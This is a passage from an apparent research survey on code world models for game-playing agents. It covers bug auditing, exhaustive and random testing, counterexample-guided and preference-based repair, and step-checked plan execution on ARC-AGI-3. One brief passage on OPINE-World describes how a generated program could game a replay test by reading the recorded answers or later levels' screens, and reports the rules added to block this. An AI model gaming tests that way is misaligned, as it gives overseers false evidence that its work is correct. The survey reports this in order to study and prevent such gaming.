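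*From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a second benchmark, follows reviews over several rounds of comments and revisions. Its best model has an F1 score slightly above 0.55. (F1 combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

People may not share language models' tendency to miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that language models judging clinical notes overlook missing facts more often than false ones. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as errors. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of either, and messages are not code, so this is a weak reason to prefer a human auditor.

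### How long do the programs get?

Longer programs also take longer to audit. The median change in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues was 189 lines. WorldCoder's longest programs are of similar size, at more than 250 lines, so a careful person could read one in about an hour.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, went well beyond that for the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their method asks a language model for hundreds of small programs, which they call experts, each stating one regularity. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The method turns each expert's answer into a probability distribution and multiplies the distributions:

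p(next | history, action) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next | history, action)^θᵢ.

The weight θᵢ sets how much expert i counts. The method fits the weights to the recorded play and deletes experts with very low weights. An expert that makes no prediction about some detail spreads its probability evenly, so it doesn't affect the prediction of that detail.

The resulting program for Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that it let the player fly around the map without constraint and included bullets, which the game doesn't have. A reader could find the bullets in the code, but the flying came from missing rules about platforms and ladders. The researchers could name both faults easily because they knew the game.

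The longer model was more accurate, correctly predicting 76 per cent of the attributes of moving objects on random test frames, against 58 per cent for WorldCoder's. Each expert is short and clear, but reading the whole model would mean working through 20 times as much text as in a typical code change. The weights also remove part of the advantage of using code. Each prediction is a probability, so it is no longer just right or wrong. When two experts conflict, the outcome depends on numbers fitted to data, so no single line of code determines it.

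### Checking every state

Running a program finds mistakes that reading misses, and for a small enough game it can find all of them. Aguilar Martín checked a synthesized tic-tac-toe program by visiting all 5,478 positions reachable from the empty board and trying all 16,167 legal moves. The program differed from the true game only in 880 finished positions, where it still listed legal moves. This doesn't affect a planner, which never looks up moves after the game is over.

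The check only has to cover positions that can occur in the true game. A planner starts from a real position, so the first wrong prediction on any simulated path must begin at one of these. In the corridor, the check covers 128 combinations of state and action. Cell 4 without the key is not one of the 16 real states, but the dash that leads there starts at cell 2, which is a real state.

Trike, the disc-placing game, has more than 3 million reachable positions on a board of side 6, and the chess-like game has far more on its 5 × 5 board. Aguilar Martín could only sample positions on these boards because there were too many to check them all.

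A tester could put the same 16,167 questions to a neural network that predicts tic-tac-toe boards. Li and colleagues point to the possibility of formal verification, which means proving that a property holds for every input without trying each one. This is harder to do with a network than with code. But someone must state the property first, and a proof that no piece ever leaves the board would not reveal a missing tiebreak.

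### Beacon, a game that random checks cannot test

When a complete check is impossible, the source of the sample matters a lot. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how badly a random sample can do. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. The players take turns, and a type-0 player must play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while a type-1 player must play 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Any other move loses at once. After eight moves each, both players guess the other's type, and the better guess wins.

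The guess is easy, because an opponent's first move reveals the type. Two competent players therefore always draw.

For a game with hidden information, the program must include a *belief function*, which takes what a player has seen and returns the hidden states that could be true. The planner then searches as if one of those states were true. Aguilar Martín wrote a belief function by hand that is correct except in the final round, where it returns the opposite type.

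A random player has an even chance of losing at every move, so a random game lasts about two moves and reaches the final round with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. The test played 2,000 random games, compared the belief function with the truth 8,156 times, and found no mismatches. The agent that used the function then lost all 1,200 of its games against an agent with the true one. The test would need about 300,000 random games to bring the chance of missing this bug below 1 per cent.

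Passing a random test does prove something. Suppose the function was fixed before the test began and passes N random games. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that a new random game runs into one of its errors is at most

ln(1/δ) / N.

For 2,000 games and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.15 per cent. Beacon's faulty function is comfortably within it. But skilled players reach the final round every time, 65,536 times as often as random ones, so a guarantee about random games doesn't apply to theirs. For a test of 40 games, the limit is 7.5 per cent, well above the 2.5 per cent of random games that the tiebreak decides. The guarantee doesn't cover a program that the language model has repaired using the same games, because the model has already seen the test.

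Two other tests caught the bug immediately. In the first, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that used the true code. That game reached the final round and produced four mismatches. The faulty function had no part in choosing the moves, so its error could not keep the game away from the positions that exposed it. The second test searched the true game directly, always exploring the deepest position first, and found the bug after 17 positions and 34 comparisons. Beacon suits this kind of search unusually well because every wrong move ends the game, which leaves a single path to follow. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding a mismatch does not prove the code correct.

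Beacon is artificial, and no language model wrote its faulty function. Someone reading the code might well have caught the error, since a line that reverses the answer in the last round looks strange. By contrast, a language model did write the faulty code for a version of tic-tac-toe that hides the centre square from both players. When Aguilar Martín withheld the hiding rule, the model's code predicted every move perfectly, but its belief function was right only 18 per cent of the time. The recorded moves could not have helped, because they contain complete board positions and do not show which squares each player can see.

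### Who has the true game?

Each of these checks, including the single game by a trusted planner, relied on the true code. An agent in an unknown environment has a few weaker substitutes.

The agent can always get the right answer from the environment itself, but each check takes one real action, and the agent must first reach the state it wants to check. Checking tic-tac-toe completely this way would take thousands of games.

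A written description of the rules is the next best option, if one exists. Zietsman argues that without one, an AI reviewer compares the code only with itself, not with what it should do. A language model's own knowledge can replace the description for a familiar game such as tic-tac-toe, but the model doesn't always recognise the limits of what it knows. In Aguilar Martín's tests, the language model replied that it did not reliably know the rules of Trike when asked directly, but when asked to write a simulator from recorded games alone, it produced wrong rules in all five attempts.

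Some checks need no reference. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program only if it runs without errors and never breaks a set of *invariants*, conditions that must hold in every state. "No box is inside a wall" would have caught the Sokoban bug, and "nobody is past the door without the key" would have caught the corridor bug. Someone has to think of each condition, but stating what a door is for may be easier than getting every line of a dash function right. Schwoebel and colleagues found that the test raised accuracy by 0.24 over accepting programs unchecked. But when a small language model wrote the programs, the test accepted all of them although none was right in every branch. They acknowledge that passing the test does not certify that the rules are correct.

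Several agents also have a language model review the code before planning, as OPINE-World does with its code critic. The review provides a second opinion but no new facts about the environment.

### Comparing rival programs

Comparing two programs can reveal a mistake even when the environment's true rules are unknown. Tang and colleagues point out that when data is scarce, several world models will fit it. If two programs reproduce all the recorded data but predict different outcomes for some action, at least one of them is wrong there.

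Suppose the language model writes a second corridor program that does check the cell a dash crosses. Both programs pass the replay check. Of the 128 combinations of state and action, they disagree on only one, the dash from cell 2. The agent can discover this before it moves by running the three-dash plan through the second program, where the plan stops at the door. It can then choose the 8-action plan, which works in both programs, or use two actions to find out which program is right.

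Comparing several programs can reveal disagreement, as a neural ensemble does and a single program cannot. The disagreement is less graded than it is between networks, because two programs' predictions either match or don't. But a person or language model can read the two programs side by side and see why they differ. That gives the reader a specific question about the game, such as whether a locked door stops a dash that would land beyond it, which nobody can get from two sets of network weights. This may be the best use of readability, because the reader no longer has to think of the missing condition without help.

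Comparing rival programs helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of two programs has a 30 per cent chance of containing a certain bug, both will contain it 9 per cent of the time when the errors are independent, and up to 30 per cent of the time when they are not. Language models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Zietsman cites a 2025 study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, who found that models voting on candidate programs often converged on the same plausible wrong answer and rejected the correct one. Choosing for variety instead recovered up to 95 per cent of the benefit that fully independent models would bring. When one world model disagrees with the rest, an agent should therefore run an experiment rather than go with the majority.

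Comparing different programs won't reveal a mistake if all their writers lacked the same fact. For the nine programs that passed the test without the tiebreak, there was no hint of it in the rulebook or the records, so comparing them at the 100-ply limit would presumably have shown nine draws.

### Code and neural models side by side

No published study appears to have tested directly whether people or programs find exploitable mistakes more easily in code than in a neural world model. In one of the nearest comparisons, Schwoebel and colleagues tested predictions over 20-step runs in three small simulations. Verified code matched the true simulation in all 24 runs, while a language model that predicted each step matched it in none. A neural network trained on 10,000 transitions was wrong on every question about states far outside its training range, and the code was right on all of them.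 This supports the claim that code with the right rules stays accurate in unfamiliar states. But the language model already had those rules when it wrote the code, and the researchers were not looking for hidden mistakes.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often two standard planners produce plans that fool a *latent* world model, a neural network that predicts a compressed version of what a camera sees. The paper compares the score the network predicts for a plan with the score measured in a simulator, and finds that the network's predictions don't reveal that these plans are bad. So here too, finding them took a trusted simulator.

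A fair test would put the same false shortcuts into a program and a neural network. Reviewers would get equal time and computing power for each, and the usual tools, such as ensembles for the network and rival programs for the code. The score would be the number of shortcuts they found before an agent acted on one.

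## Are the mistakes easier to fix when the model is readable code?

Once someone has found a bug in a program, the fix can be very small. In the corridor, the agent dashes right from cell 2 and stays where it is, and the failed dash becomes a counterexample. The repaired function applies its two existing checks to the cell the dash crosses as well as the cell where it lands:

```python
    for cell in [(x + dx, y + dy), landing]:
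        if cell not in FLOOR:
            return state
        if cell == DOOR and not has_key:
            return state
```

This changes the prediction for one of the 128 combinations of state and action. Breadth-first search then returns the 8-action plan that fetches the key. The failed dash stays in the record, so the replay check will reject any later version of the program that makes the same mistake.

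The counterexample is consistent with other fixes, though. The language model could write that dashing right from cell 2 never works, which fits the evidence but is useless on a level with a door somewhere else. It could also forbid dashing across a door even with the key. The agent has never held the key, so nothing in the record contradicts that rule. The 8-action plan would work because it lands on the door cell and never dashes across it, so this pessimistic mistake would stay in the program. The record does exclude some bad fixes, such as a rule that no dash can start beside a door, because the agent has already dashed from cell 2 back to cell 0.

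### Counterexample-guided repair in PatchWorld

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026, preprint) automates this kind of repair for seven text environments, including a maze, Wordle, an online shop and household tasks. A language model writes one program per environment from recorded play. The text leaves things out, such as the contents of a closed drawer, so the program keeps a *belief*, its current estimate of the state. One function updates the belief after an action, another predicts the text the agent will see next, and a third corrects the belief when the real text arrives.

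The prompt holds at most 60 transitions. Bai and colleagues choose them to show each type of action both succeeding and failing, since successes alone give a language model no evidence of an action's preconditions. They then replay the program on a separate validation set of recordings and sort its failures by type. The program may fail to load, crash while reading the text, fail to update its belief, get a fact about the state wrong, or write the wrong text. They rank crashes as more severe than wrong predictions.

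Each repair prompt contains the current program, a short diagnosis of the most common failure, the rules of the interface and the 16 highest-ranked counterexamples, with the input, the expected output and the actual output for each. A diagnosis might be that the program forgets the surrounding walls whenever a wall blocks a move. The language model returns a complete new program. The numbers of calls that Bai and colleagues report work out to four candidate programs per round. Each candidate gets a score,

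Σ (1 + ¼·σ(e)),

where the sum runs over all its errors e on the validation set, and σ(e) is the severity rank of the error. Lower is better. The best candidate replaces the current program if it has a lower score, or the same score with fewer errors. Otherwise the repair stops.

Bai and colleagues intend this rule to reject patches that fix the examples shown in the prompt but break other transitions. If all errors are equally severe, however, the system still accepts a patch that fixes 30 transitions and breaks 12, because the overall score falls. The counterexamples in the prompt come from the validation set used to decide whether to accept a patch, so the language model can fit its program to that set. The final evaluation uses a third set of recordings, which the repair never uses.

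The table gives validation errors before and after repair, added up over the seven environments.

| Language model | Errors before repair | Errors after repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 17,510 | 3,741 | 78.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 15,161 | 4,388 | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6,132 | 5,409 | 11.8% |

Results varied a lot between environments. With Qwen, errors in the simulated science experiments fell from 3,472 to 24, but in Wordle only from 475 to 446. None of the 21 programs reached zero errors. Every repair ended before its limit of 15 rounds because no candidate improved on the current program.

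Repair also helped on the recordings kept for the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues measured the overlap in words between predicted and actual text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks an agent completed when it used the program to look one step ahead. In a version that adds a table of exact texts from the training data, leaving out repair lowered the overlap from 0.69 to 0.60 and the success rate from 72.9 to 65.0 per cent. Removing the table lowered the overlap to 0.57 but raised the success rate to 76.4 per cent, so here too the more accurate model was less useful.

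In the maze, one repair corrected a goal test that treated any text containing the word "Success" as a solved maze, even though the opening message contains that word in an example. The accepted patch also kept the walls in the belief after a blocked move. Errors fell from 127 to 109.

The maze program that Bai and colleagues print has another fault, which a reader can spot in a few minutes. After a move, it updates the player's position but not the list of surrounding walls, so every new cell has the same walls as the first. If there is no wall to the right at the start, the player can keep moving right forever. This does little harm when an agent looks only one step ahead and then reads the real text, but a deeper search would return plans that pass through walls.

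### A rule that examples did not teach

This method assumes that a language model can work out a rule from transitions that contradict its program. Aguilar Martín tested this on the chess-like game with the tiebreak. A small model (GPT-5.4-mini) and a large one (GPT-5.4) received the rulebook without the tiebreak, along with various kinds of examples in which the tiebreak applied. Planners using the programs the models wrote then played against the true code as before. Equal play would score about 0.50.

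| What the language model received | Examples of the tiebreak | Replay accuracy | Score in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0 | 1.000 | 0.28 |
| Games from skilled play | about 2 | 0.9996 | 0.28 |
| Games by the current program, added over three rounds | 3 to 11 | 0.994 to 0.997, and 0.00 in one round | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Constructed positions, small model | 120 | 0.916 | 0.35 |
| Constructed positions, large model | 120 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
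| Positions from real games, small model | 54 | 0.959 | 0.35 |
| Positions from real games, large model | 54 | 0.959 | 0.42 |
| Complete rulebook and constructed positions | 120 | 1.000 | 0.53 |

Aguilar Martín read each program to see whether it contained the tiebreak. Only the program written from the complete rulebook did, and it was correct on the first attempt. Testing on better games revealed an error, because accuracy dropped below 1, but the language model never identified what was missing.

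The constructed positions did the most damage. They cannot arise in real play, and when the large model tried to fit them, it broke parts of the program that had been correct. An agent in an unfamiliar game could not construct such examples anyway, because it would need the true rules to label them.

Each row is based on one program per model and on 30 or 40 games. With 40 games, a score of 0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.16 to 0.43, so the differences among the failed repairs mean little. In a larger and more convincing experiment, Aguilar Martín had each model write 20 programs from 40 random games, 20 from 120 and 20 from 200, and drew fresh games for every round of repair. All 120 programs lacked the tiebreak, although a set of 200 random games contains no example of it less than 1 per cent of the time.

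Aguilar Martín then found a flaw in this experiment. The error messages sent to the language model stopped after 200 characters and never included the expected result, and the prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, too few to reach the end of a 100-ply game. The language model therefore received hardly any of the evidence in the test. In a rerun of 12 programs, the messages included both the expected and the predicted result for each mismatch. All 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak. Nine got everything else right and stuck at about 0.999 accuracy, and the other three ended between 0.11 and 0.59. The preprint reports no such rerun for the trials in the table, so these 12 programs are the better evidence.

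Most of this evidence comes from a single family of models. In smaller trials, three programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B and two by Claude Sonnet also lacked the rule. In one case, Claude examined the mismatched positions and decided that scoring them as draws "already matched the specification".

Claude's remark suggests another explanation for the failures. The language model had a rulebook that seemed to account for these positions, and it may have trusted the rulebook over the data. An agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game has no rulebook, so it might take the counterexamples more seriously. But it would also have to infer all the other rules, which no program managed for the chess-like game when Aguilar Martín withheld the rulebook. Aguilar Martín acknowledges that stronger models, or agents that can investigate for themselves, may succeed.

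### Do successful repairs elsewhere contradict this?

PatchWorld's programs improved a great deal without a complete set of rules. This need not contradict Aguilar Martín's result, because the two studies measure different things. Bai and colleagues count the errors that remain, while Aguilar Martín checks whether the program contains one particular rule. By PatchWorld's measure, the nine programs stuck at 0.999 would be almost complete successes. But one of the 24 errors left in the science experiments could be the one that matters to a planner. Lehmann and colleagues also found that automatic repair in Tycho raised accuracy but not score.

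The rules also differ in how easy they are to infer. When a dash fails in front of a locked door, the cause is familiar and visible. The fault is just as visible when a program reports success in the middle of a maze. The tiebreak is harder to infer. Its counterexample is a game that the program scored as a draw but one side won. To explain it, the language model has to think of counting the pieces and notice that the count matters only at the 100th ply.

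Work on related tasks supports this distinction. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested how language models correct wrong answers about what a machine must do. A checker named the requirement that an answer violated, either alone or with a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the answer failed. Adding the counterexample raised the share of wrong answers repaired by 18.5 percentage points. However, the rules were already written down, so the language model only had to apply them.

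Fitting even the known examples can take more than one attempt. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) asked language models to infer regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, from examples in the prompt. The answers did not always agree with all the examples, so the researchers added a loop that points out the failures and asks again.

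If the record contains no example of a rule, no learner can infer the rule from the record alone. Aguilar Martín proves this by comparing a program that has the rule with an otherwise identical one that lacks it. Both make the same predictions on every recorded transition, so any score based on those predictions is the same for both. To prefer the correct program, a learner needs a written rule or prior knowledge. The argument also applies to neural networks.

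### Repairing a neural model with preferences

A neural world model has no line of code to edit, so it has to be repaired by further training. This usually means collecting more transitions, which can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses human judgements of realism instead. A person sees two imagined transitions, such as one where the agent walks through a wall and one where it stops, and says which is more realistic. The question has to be about realism because a person who is asked which transition is better for solving the maze may pick the walk through the wall, which is quicker.

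The training uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the two transitions. Write ℓ(A) for the logarithm of the probability of transition A. The model's predicted chance that a person will pick A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

Suppose the model gives stopping at the wall a probability of 0.1 and walking through it 0.9. The formula then gives a 10 per cent chance that the person picks stopping. When the person does pick it, training adjusts the weights to raise that chance, which makes stopping more probable relative to walking through the wall.

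If RENEW asked about randomly chosen transitions, most of its questions would be wasted on transitions the model already predicts well. It therefore trains an ensemble of three networks and asks more often about states where they disagree. In the main test, each network first learned a maze from 500 transitions and then received 1,600 preference labels. The table gives the percentage of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

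| Maze | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

The repaired models are much better, but a planner could still exploit them. If half the cells of the largest maze are open and the agent can move in four directions, there are 800 combinations of cell and move. An error rate of 5.1 per cent leaves about 41 of them wrong, and a single error can open a shortcut. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and disagreement within the ensemble but did not run a planner in the repaired models, so how much exploitation fell is unknown.

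The labels came from a program with access to the true dynamics, not from people. The program picked whichever transition was closer to the truth. Human judges would probably catch an agent walking through a wall but miss subtler errors, or errors in rules specific to one game.

Learning from preferences is also inefficient. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained a model from scratch, they needed about a million preference labels to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW makes sense when a fairly good model already exists and new transitions are hard to get.

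Further training can also spoil predictions that were right. On Sokoban, training on 100,000 evenly spread labels raised the average error from 0.0377 to 0.0428, while RENEW lowered it to 0.0257. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that evenly spread labels let inaccurate imagined transitions overwrite correct knowledge, and that RENEW avoids this by focusing on where the model is probably already wrong. But on two control tasks with continuous states, a car on a hill and a swinging pendulum, evenly spread labels gave lower errors than RENEW in one of the two settings tested.

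### Comparing the two kinds of repair

The corridor fix changed only a few lines and one prediction. Automatic code repairs often change more. PatchWorld's language model rewrites the whole program each time, so any rule may change, but a line-by-line comparison of the two versions shows which ones did. Training a network further adjusts weights that many predictions share, and comparing the weights does not show which predictions changed.

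Repairs can have side effects in both code and networks, and in these experiments they were more severe in code. The large model's program went from nearly perfect to 0.4 per cent accuracy, while the badly repaired Sokoban network had an average error about 14 per cent higher. Replaying the old record after each repair, and keeping the old version if the new one does worse, protects both kinds of model. RENEW does not do this because it assumes that the original data may be unavailable, for privacy reasons, for instance. A network's owner who still had the data could use PatchWorld's acceptance rule.

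Code needs much less data when the rule is easy to guess. One failed dash may be enough, compared with 1,600 labels for a maze. When the rule is hard to guess, even 120 examples may not be enough. But a person who knows the rule can state it in a sentence, and the language model will write it into the program. A network trained on transitions cannot be corrected with a sentence. This may be the biggest practical advantage of code, although it depends on someone knowing the rule.

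The evidence that a fix will last is also stronger for code. A deterministic program that passes a test will keep passing it until someone changes the program, so retesting each new version on a growing record of old failures keeps old bugs from returning. Aguilar Martín's larger experiment kept no such record. Each round of repair used a new batch of games and discarded the previous one. With 120 games per batch, 6 of the small model's 20 programs passed without the tiebreak because they were tested on a batch in which it never applied. The chance of this is 4.6 per cent for a single batch, but it rises to 28 per cent over seven batches, the most a repair could go through. Keeping every earlier game in the test would have held the figure to 4.6 per cent or less.

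The same record can test a network, but each round of training may slightly change any of its predictions, so the whole test has to run again after each round, with some tolerance for error.

No published study appears to have repaired a program and a neural network on the same task. Schwoebel and colleagues compared code only with networks as first trained. Bai and colleagues compared their repaired programs with a small language model trained on the same recordings to predict the next text, but they did not try to repair the language model. It predicted the text far better, with a word overlap of 0.85 against 0.57 for the program without the table. However, the agent that used its predictions completed 63.5 per cent of tasks, against 76.4 per cent with the program.

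## How do agents avoid acting on a plan that only works in the model?

An agent can fix a mistake in its world-model code only after finding it, so it usually plans with code that still contains a few. Some recent agents therefore test the code before planning with it, compare each prediction with what happens, and drop the plan when the two differ. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from 2026 preprints in which researchers tested their own agents on ARC-AGI-3.

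### The games

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released the full set of 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which have 183 levels in total. The levels within a game share rules and usually get harder. Nobody tells the player what the buttons do or how to win. When an attempt fails, the player has to press RESET, which counts as an action and restarts the level.

The human baseline in the scoring formula comes from people playing a game for the first time. A level can earn at most 115 points and a game at most 100, with later levels counting for more. An agent reaches the 115-point cap when it uses about 93 per cent of the baseline's actions, and the points above 100 can make up for an inefficient level elsewhere.

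Rodionov reports that in March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent on games that people can solve. By the summer, two agents built on Lehmann and colleagues' Tycho system had scored 100 on the public set, which contains the easier games that the foundation published for demonstration. The foundation keeps other games private to test whether an agent can handle games it has not seen before, so the public scores are mainly useful for comparing designs.

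### Stopping at the first mismatch

Rodionov's first agent carries out its plans through a small program called the plan executor, which simulates the planned actions in the world model and sends the same actions to the game. After each action, it waits for any animation to finish and compares the predicted screen with the real one. If even one cell differs, it stops and saves both screens for the agent to inspect. It also stops when the level ends, whether in success or failure.

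In the corridor, the executor would stop after the second dash, and the agent could repair the program and still finish in 10 actions, for 64 points. Without the executor, the agent would waste the third dash too and finish in 11 actions, for 53 points. The executor saves more actions when the plan is longer. If a false plan has 50 actions and the first wrong prediction comes at the fifth, checking each step stops the plan after 5 actions instead of 50.

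Stopping, like replanning, would achieve nothing if the agent kept the same program, so the prompt tells the agent to treat a mismatch as a fault in the model and fix it before continuing.

### Testing the code before the plan

OPINE-World, an agent by Courtis and colleagues, does more of the checking before it plans. It searches for a route to the goal only in code that reproduces the whole record of play.

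A program could pass this test by looking up the answers in the file of recorded transitions, so OPINE-World rejects any program that refers to that file. It also forbids the reward function from reading saved starting screens of later levels, because those screens would reveal when a level had ended.

A program can also pass by fitting only one layout, as with the rule that dashing right from cell 2 of the corridor never works. At scheduled points, a second language model agent, the critic, reads code that has passed and looks for constants tied to one layout, interactions the code leaves out, and generalizations the evidence doesn't support. If a criticism holds up, the system repairs the code and replays the record again. If only a new observation could settle the criticism, the agent keeps it as an open hypothesis and a suggestion for an experiment.

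The planner cannot run until the agent has completed one level, because before then the agent has seen no reward and any goal would be a guess. The system also tests the planner on the starting positions of levels the agent has already solved. The agent then carries out a short stretch of the plan, comparing the predicted and observed state after each action, and discards the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. The agent may delay repairing the program for up to five moves while it collects related counterexamples, but it cannot use the faulty program to search for reward in the meantime.

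A program that passes a replay of the recorded actions can still mispredict other transitions. Courtis and colleagues gave their system a record of 757 actions from one demanding game and tested the resulting programs on 100,000 transitions from random play. On average over five runs, the programs predicted every object correctly in 83.9 per cent of the transitions. The step-by-step comparison is meant to catch the remaining errors.

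### One action at a time

In Tycho, a language model called the actor plays the game. Tycho's planner starts from the state the world model reaches after replaying the level so far. When it finds a route to the goal, it stores a hash of the expected screen for each step. A hash is a short code that changes if the data it was computed from changes. Tycho then offers the actor the plan's next action only if the real screen matches the stored hash, the action is available, and nobody has edited the world model since the plan was made. The last condition matters because an edit may have removed the bug the plan relied on.

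In one game, cd82, the player reproduces a picture by moving paint droppers over a canvas. Before the fifth level, the model had matched all 38 recorded transitions, and it found a 13-action solution. The actor followed that solution and completed the level on the first attempt.

In the ninth level of another game, tu93, the check caught a mistake. The model predicted that the player could safely enter a patrolling enemy's cell because the enemy would move away. The player survived, but only because touching the enemy from the side made it explode. Because the screen didn't match the prediction, Tycho's builder, a language model agent that writes and repairs the code, added the new rule. The repaired program matched all 168 recorded transitions. A breadth-first search of 33 states then found a 12-action route, which the actor followed to the end.

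Checking every step in this way takes computing time, because Tycho calls a language model around each action. Its run with Claude Opus 5 needed 15,100 calls, which cost an estimated $2,990. Rodionov's executor is an ordinary program, so it can compare screens without a language model. Lehmann and colleagues suggest improving their own system with a similar executor.

### How much of the model has to be right?

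Lehmann and colleagues call a model *route-sufficient* for a plan if three things hold after each action in the plan. The real screen must be one that the model allows, the real outcome (ongoing, completed or failed) must match the predicted one, and the next action must be available in both the game and the model. If all three hold throughout, the plan works in the game as it does in the model. The proof takes the actions one at a time, and each step starts from the agreement established in the previous one.

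A model can be route-sufficient for a plan even if it is wrong away from the plan's route. The faulty corridor program is route-sufficient for the 8-action plan that fetches the key, because that plan never uses the faulty dash, but it is not route-sufficient for the three-dash plan. A step-checker tests the same conditions in order while the plan runs, so it gets each result just after the agent takes the action being checked.

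The definition also explains why a rough model can be good enough. On the seventh level of tu93, Tycho reduced the 64 by 64 screen to a map of 9 by 13 rooms and did not predict the row that displays the remaining moves. Its search found a 13-action route that removed a hazard on the way, and the route worked.

### Text notes, code and verification

The systems above combine several precautions, which makes it hard to tell which of them help. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov compared four versions of a coding agent, each adding a requirement to the one before:

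- The textual version keeps written notes on the rules. It can still write throwaway scripts.
- The executable version must also maintain a world model and a planner in code, in any form it likes.
- The simplification version also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
- The verification version also gets a fixed layout for its code, an instruction to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and programs that test whether it does.

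Each version played the 25 public games once with each of two OpenAI models at each of two reasoning-effort settings, for 400 playthroughs in total. The table shows the average scores.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
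| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The verification version scored highest in every setting. Its lead over the simplification version was 8.6 and 7.3 points at high effort, but only 0.6 and 1.7 at extra high effort, perhaps because a model that reasons for longer does some of the checking unprompted. Requiring code without any checks lowered the score in three of the four settings. The choice of language model and reasoning effort affected the score more than any of these changes.

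Each cell has only one run, so the differences of a point or two mean little. Scores on individual games vary a lot between runs. In Rodionov's first study, for example, the weaker GPT-5.4 scored 100 on a game where GPT-5.5 scored 57.8. The verification version also used far more computing resources, and its advantage could come from the ready-made code layout as well as from the tests.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about step-checked execution. The plan executor was in the verification version's workspace, but no prompt mentioned it, so any benefit came mainly from testing the code against past observations. Measuring the executor's effect would require comparing two agents that differ only in whether they stop at a mismatch.

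A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, narrowed the gap further. The verification version completed every public level at the two highest effort settings, scoring about 99. At the highest setting, the textual version also completed every level, with 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games, so it may have seen material about them in training. Still, a strong enough model doesn't need a written simulator for these games, and an agent without one can't act on a plan that works only in the simulator.

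### More accurate models, lower scores

Lehmann and colleagues asked who should decide when to build or repair the model. They tested four policies with Claude Opus 4.8, running the 25 games once under each. In the first, the actor had no world model and reasoned directly from the record of play. In the second, the actor wrote the model itself whenever it chose to. In the third, it could ask the builder for one. In the fourth, the system called the builder whenever the model failed a test, at the start of each new level, and after each failed attempt.

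| Policy | Calls to the builder | Next screen predicted correctly | Levels completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | none | none | 157 | 79.07 |
| Actor writes the model | none | 13.9% | 162 | 85.36 |
| Actor asks the builder | 147 | 16.2% | 166 | 88.49 |
| Automatic repair | 1,192 | 88.1% | 162 | 83.07 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate models, yet it scored 5.4 points lower than letting the actor decide when to ask. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that matching past screens doesn't show that a model has the right goal, or that consulting it improves the next action.

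The accuracy column exaggerates the difference between the models. A prediction counts as correct only if every cell the model predicts is right, so one wrong digit in a corner fails the whole screen. By the end of the runs, the models that the actor requested got 97 per cent of cells right, which could easily have been good enough for the routes that mattered.

The score difference is also uncertain. When Lehmann and colleagues recalculated it for random resamples of the 25 games, the 95 per cent interval ran from −6.7 to 16.4 points, so the order could reverse with a different mix of games. Automatic repair failed to finish seven games, and in five of them it ran out of its 3,500 language model calls. Its lower score may therefore partly reflect how many calls the repairs used. The advantage of asking the builder over having no world model is more certain, at 9.4 points with an interval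 from 4.0 to 15.8.

### False goals

Checking each step of a plan against the model's prediction catches a wrong movement rule as soon as the agent relies on it. A wrong goal is much harder to catch, because every screen along the way may match its prediction. In the version of the corridor where the code wrongly treats the key's green cell as the goal, all three moves go as planned but the level doesn't end, so the agent discovers the error only after using every action in the plan.

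This happened to Tycho in a game called sk48, in which a gripper moves coloured blocks. The builder repeatedly reported a program that reproduced every observed move. But no level had ended yet, so the record contained no example of a win. The actor and the builder guessed the goal from the pictures at the edge of the screen, trying a horizontal train of colours, then a vertical dock, then arrangements that included the gripper's position. The planner found a way to reach each one in the simulator, but the game went on each time. After 13 calls to the builder and 314 actions, the agent had completed no levels. The automatic repair policy completed all eight levels of the same game, so the goal could be discovered.

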